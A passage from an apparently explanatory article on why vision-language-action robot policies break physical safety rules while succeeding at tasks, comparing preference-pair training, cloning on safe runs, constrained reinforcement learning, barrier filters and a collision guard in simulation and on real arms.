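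There is reason to suspect that the policies copied some of their violations from the demonstrations. People recorded the LIBERO demonstrations by remote control, years before Fan and colleagues chose these limits, and the benchmark's success test checks only whether the robot achieved the goal. Fan and colleagues point out that nothing in current training or evaluation penalises an unsafe path. On four of the tasks they tested, even the policy with the fewest violations broke a rule in more than half of its successful runs. On one of these, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a rule in every successful run. A fault that different models share so consistently probably comes from the task, the rule or the training data.

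On other tasks, the violations were avoidable. In one, the robot has to pick up a bowl that stands on a smaller dish. Fan and colleagues ran $\pi_{0.5}$ eight times from each of 20 starting arrangements, and 19 of the arrangements produced both safe and unsafe successes. These results don't show whether the demonstrators recorded safe or unsafe runs.

Replaying the demonstrations in the simulator and scoring them with the same rules would be a direct check. Scoring takes little compute, since Fan and colleagues scored 600 stored runs in 1.3 seconds on one processor core, but the replay would also have to record contact forces and the positions of nearby objects. Without such a check, it is premature to assume that the supervisor was safe under the eight rules. A demonstration is safe only with respect to a particular $K$, so a supervisor who was careful by her own standards may still have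 broken these rules.

This explanation does not account for the collisions in *LIBERO-Safety*. Its planner and screening kept collisions out of the demonstrations, but the cloned policies still collided.

### Safe runs alone, and safe runs paired with unsafe ones

Fan and colleagues also used their scores for training. They ran 1,600 trials of $\pi_{0.5}$ on ten LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 1,577, but 202 of those successes broke a rule, nearly always by moving a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres. They then formed 607 pairs of successes, each with a safe and an unsafe one from the same starting arrangement.

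They trained on the pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, a method that compares a preferred example with a rejected one. Let $L_\theta(e)$ be the imitation loss of the policy on run $e$ and $L_{\text{ref}}(e)$ the loss before this training. For a safe run $e^+$ and an unsafe run $e^-$, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \log\Big(1 + e^{\beta\,[(L_\theta(e^+) - L_{\text{ref}}(e^+)) - (L_\theta(e^-) - L_{\text{ref}}(e^-))]}\Big) + \lambda L_\theta(e^+).$$

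At the start, the bracket is zero and the first term is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training lowers the imitation loss on the safe run by 0.005 and raises it on the unsafe run by 0.005. With $\beta = 200$, the exponent is $-2$ and the first term falls to 0.13. This term could also fall if the policy got worse at imitating both runs, but faster on the unsafe one. The second term, with $\lambda = 20$, counteracts this by rewarding imitation of the safe run.

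The researchers compared this with further cloning on successful runs. All the tests used 200 runs from starting arrangements not in the training data.

| Training | Safe runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original $\pi_{0.5}$ | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| Cloning random successes, safe or not | 84.0% | 99.0% |
| Cloning random safe successes | 86.0% | 99.0% |
| Cloning safe successes, mostly from the two worst tasks | 88.0% | 99.5% |
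| Preference pairs, drawn uniformly | 87.5% | 98.5% |
| Preference pairs, drawn evenly across tasks (mean of three trainings) | 90.8% | 98.7% |

Removing the unsafe runs before cloning did only two percentage points better than keeping them, a difference of four runs in 200. The best preference training reduced unsafe runs from 15.0% to 9.2%. This fits the argument that safe examples show what to do but not which alternatives are unsafe. A pair of runs that differ mainly in whether the robot nudged the neighbouring bowl directly trains the network to prefer the path that avoids it.

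The evidence is not decisive. Training with evenly drawn pairs was run three times and gave 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%, while each other method was trained only once. The worst of the three runs was barely better than focused cloning on safe runs, and uniform pairs did slightly worse than that. The improvement was also mainly in one kind of violation, on tasks the policy had practised.

Collecting the pairs was easy because the policy made mistakes in a simulator and the written rules labelled them. In three starting arrangements of another task, however, $\pi_{0.5}$ sometimes completed the task unsafely but never safely, so those runs could not form pairs.

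### Constraints during training and at run time

SafeVLA, from 2025, uses constrained reinforcement learning. After initial training, the robot practises in a simulated environment called Safety-CHORES, which records a cost for each violation, and training limits the total cost. According to Fan and colleagues, that cost is defined only for Safety-CHORES, so it cannot be compared with the rates above. This approach lets the policy experience unsafe actions, but someone must first define the cost and build a simulator in which violations are harmless.

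VLSA, also called AEGIS, appeared in December 2025 and plugs a constraint layer into an existing model. Its researchers tested it on SafeLIBERO, a version of the tabletop tasks with physical hazards. The *LIBERO-Safety* team also tried a run-time layer, a barrier filter adapted to models that output several controls at once. The filter changes the whole sequence as little as possible and keeps it smooth, subject to

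$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t) - \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \ge 0,$$

where $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required margin. Apart from the slack $\xi_t$, this is the usual barrier condition written for separate time steps. The slack lets the filter break the condition at a price when it finds no better solution, so the filter doesn't guarantee safety. It also needs the distance to every obstacle that matters, which the model's demonstrations do not supply.

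*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) studied six simulated agents, some of them vision-language-action models, that follow written directions through a building. Standard tests let an agent that walks into a wall slide along it, and under this rule 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included a collision. When the simulator blocked the movement instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, so some of the agents' success had depended on sliding.

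The agents' action scores predicted collisions poorly, while depth images and recent movements predicted them better. The actions close to the preferred one also rarely included a safe alternative, which is a problem for filters such as SECURE that look for a safe control among samples from the policy.

Pham and colleagues therefore added a guard that does not use the policy's scores. It blocks a forward step if the step would leave less than 5 centimetres of clearance, or if the agent has already tried it from the same position and hardly moved. The guard then turns the agent to the nearest clear heading, moves it one step if that is safe, and returns control to the policy. After blocking three steps in a row because of the depth image, it allows further steps so that the agent does not get stuck, so it cannot guarantee safety either.

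The results below come from different tests and do not rank the remedies, but they show how much each one changed.

| Remedy | Unsafe behaviour | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50 ($\pi_{0.5}$) | Runs with a collision: 12.7% → 10.0% | 48.9% → 51.3% |
| Further cloning on random safe runs | Runs that broke a rule: 15.0% → 14.0% | 99.5% → 99.0% |
| Preference pairs, drawn evenly across tasks | Runs that broke a rule: 15.0% → 9.2% | 99.5% → 98.7% |
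| Collision guard, with sliding blocked (five agents) | 62–98% fewer steps with a collision | Up 6.9 to 29.3 points |

When the agent could not slide along walls, the guard improved both safety and success, because an agent stuck against a wall cannot reach its goal. With sliding allowed, the guard left the success rate unchanged and raised the share of successes without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points. Preventing collisions was also easier here than it is for a robot arm, because only a forward step could cause a collision and stopping was always safe.

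### The few tests on real robots

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. *LIBERO-Safety* tested its barrier filter on a physical arm in one scenario, where $\pi_0$ had to move a bowl to a plate past a fragile bottle in its path. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter, but went around it and finished the task when the filter was on. This test shows that the filter can run on a real robot, but it doesn't measure how often the filter works.

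Fan and colleagues trained a small model, SmolVLA, on 200 demonstrations recorded with a low-cost arm, then tested it on the same arm. The robot had to pick up packaged groceries from a table with other objects on it and put them in a box. The arm had no usable force sensors, so one of the researchers watched the videos and checked two of the eight rules: whether the robot moved another object and whether it lost its grip.

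The robot succeeded in 26 of 40 runs. In four of those 26 (15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 34%), the package slipped or fell too early but still ended up in the box. The robot moved another object in five runs, four of which were failures. These results can't be compared closely with the simulated rates because the sample is small and the labels are visual, but they confirm that a real robot can break a safety rule and still finish its task.
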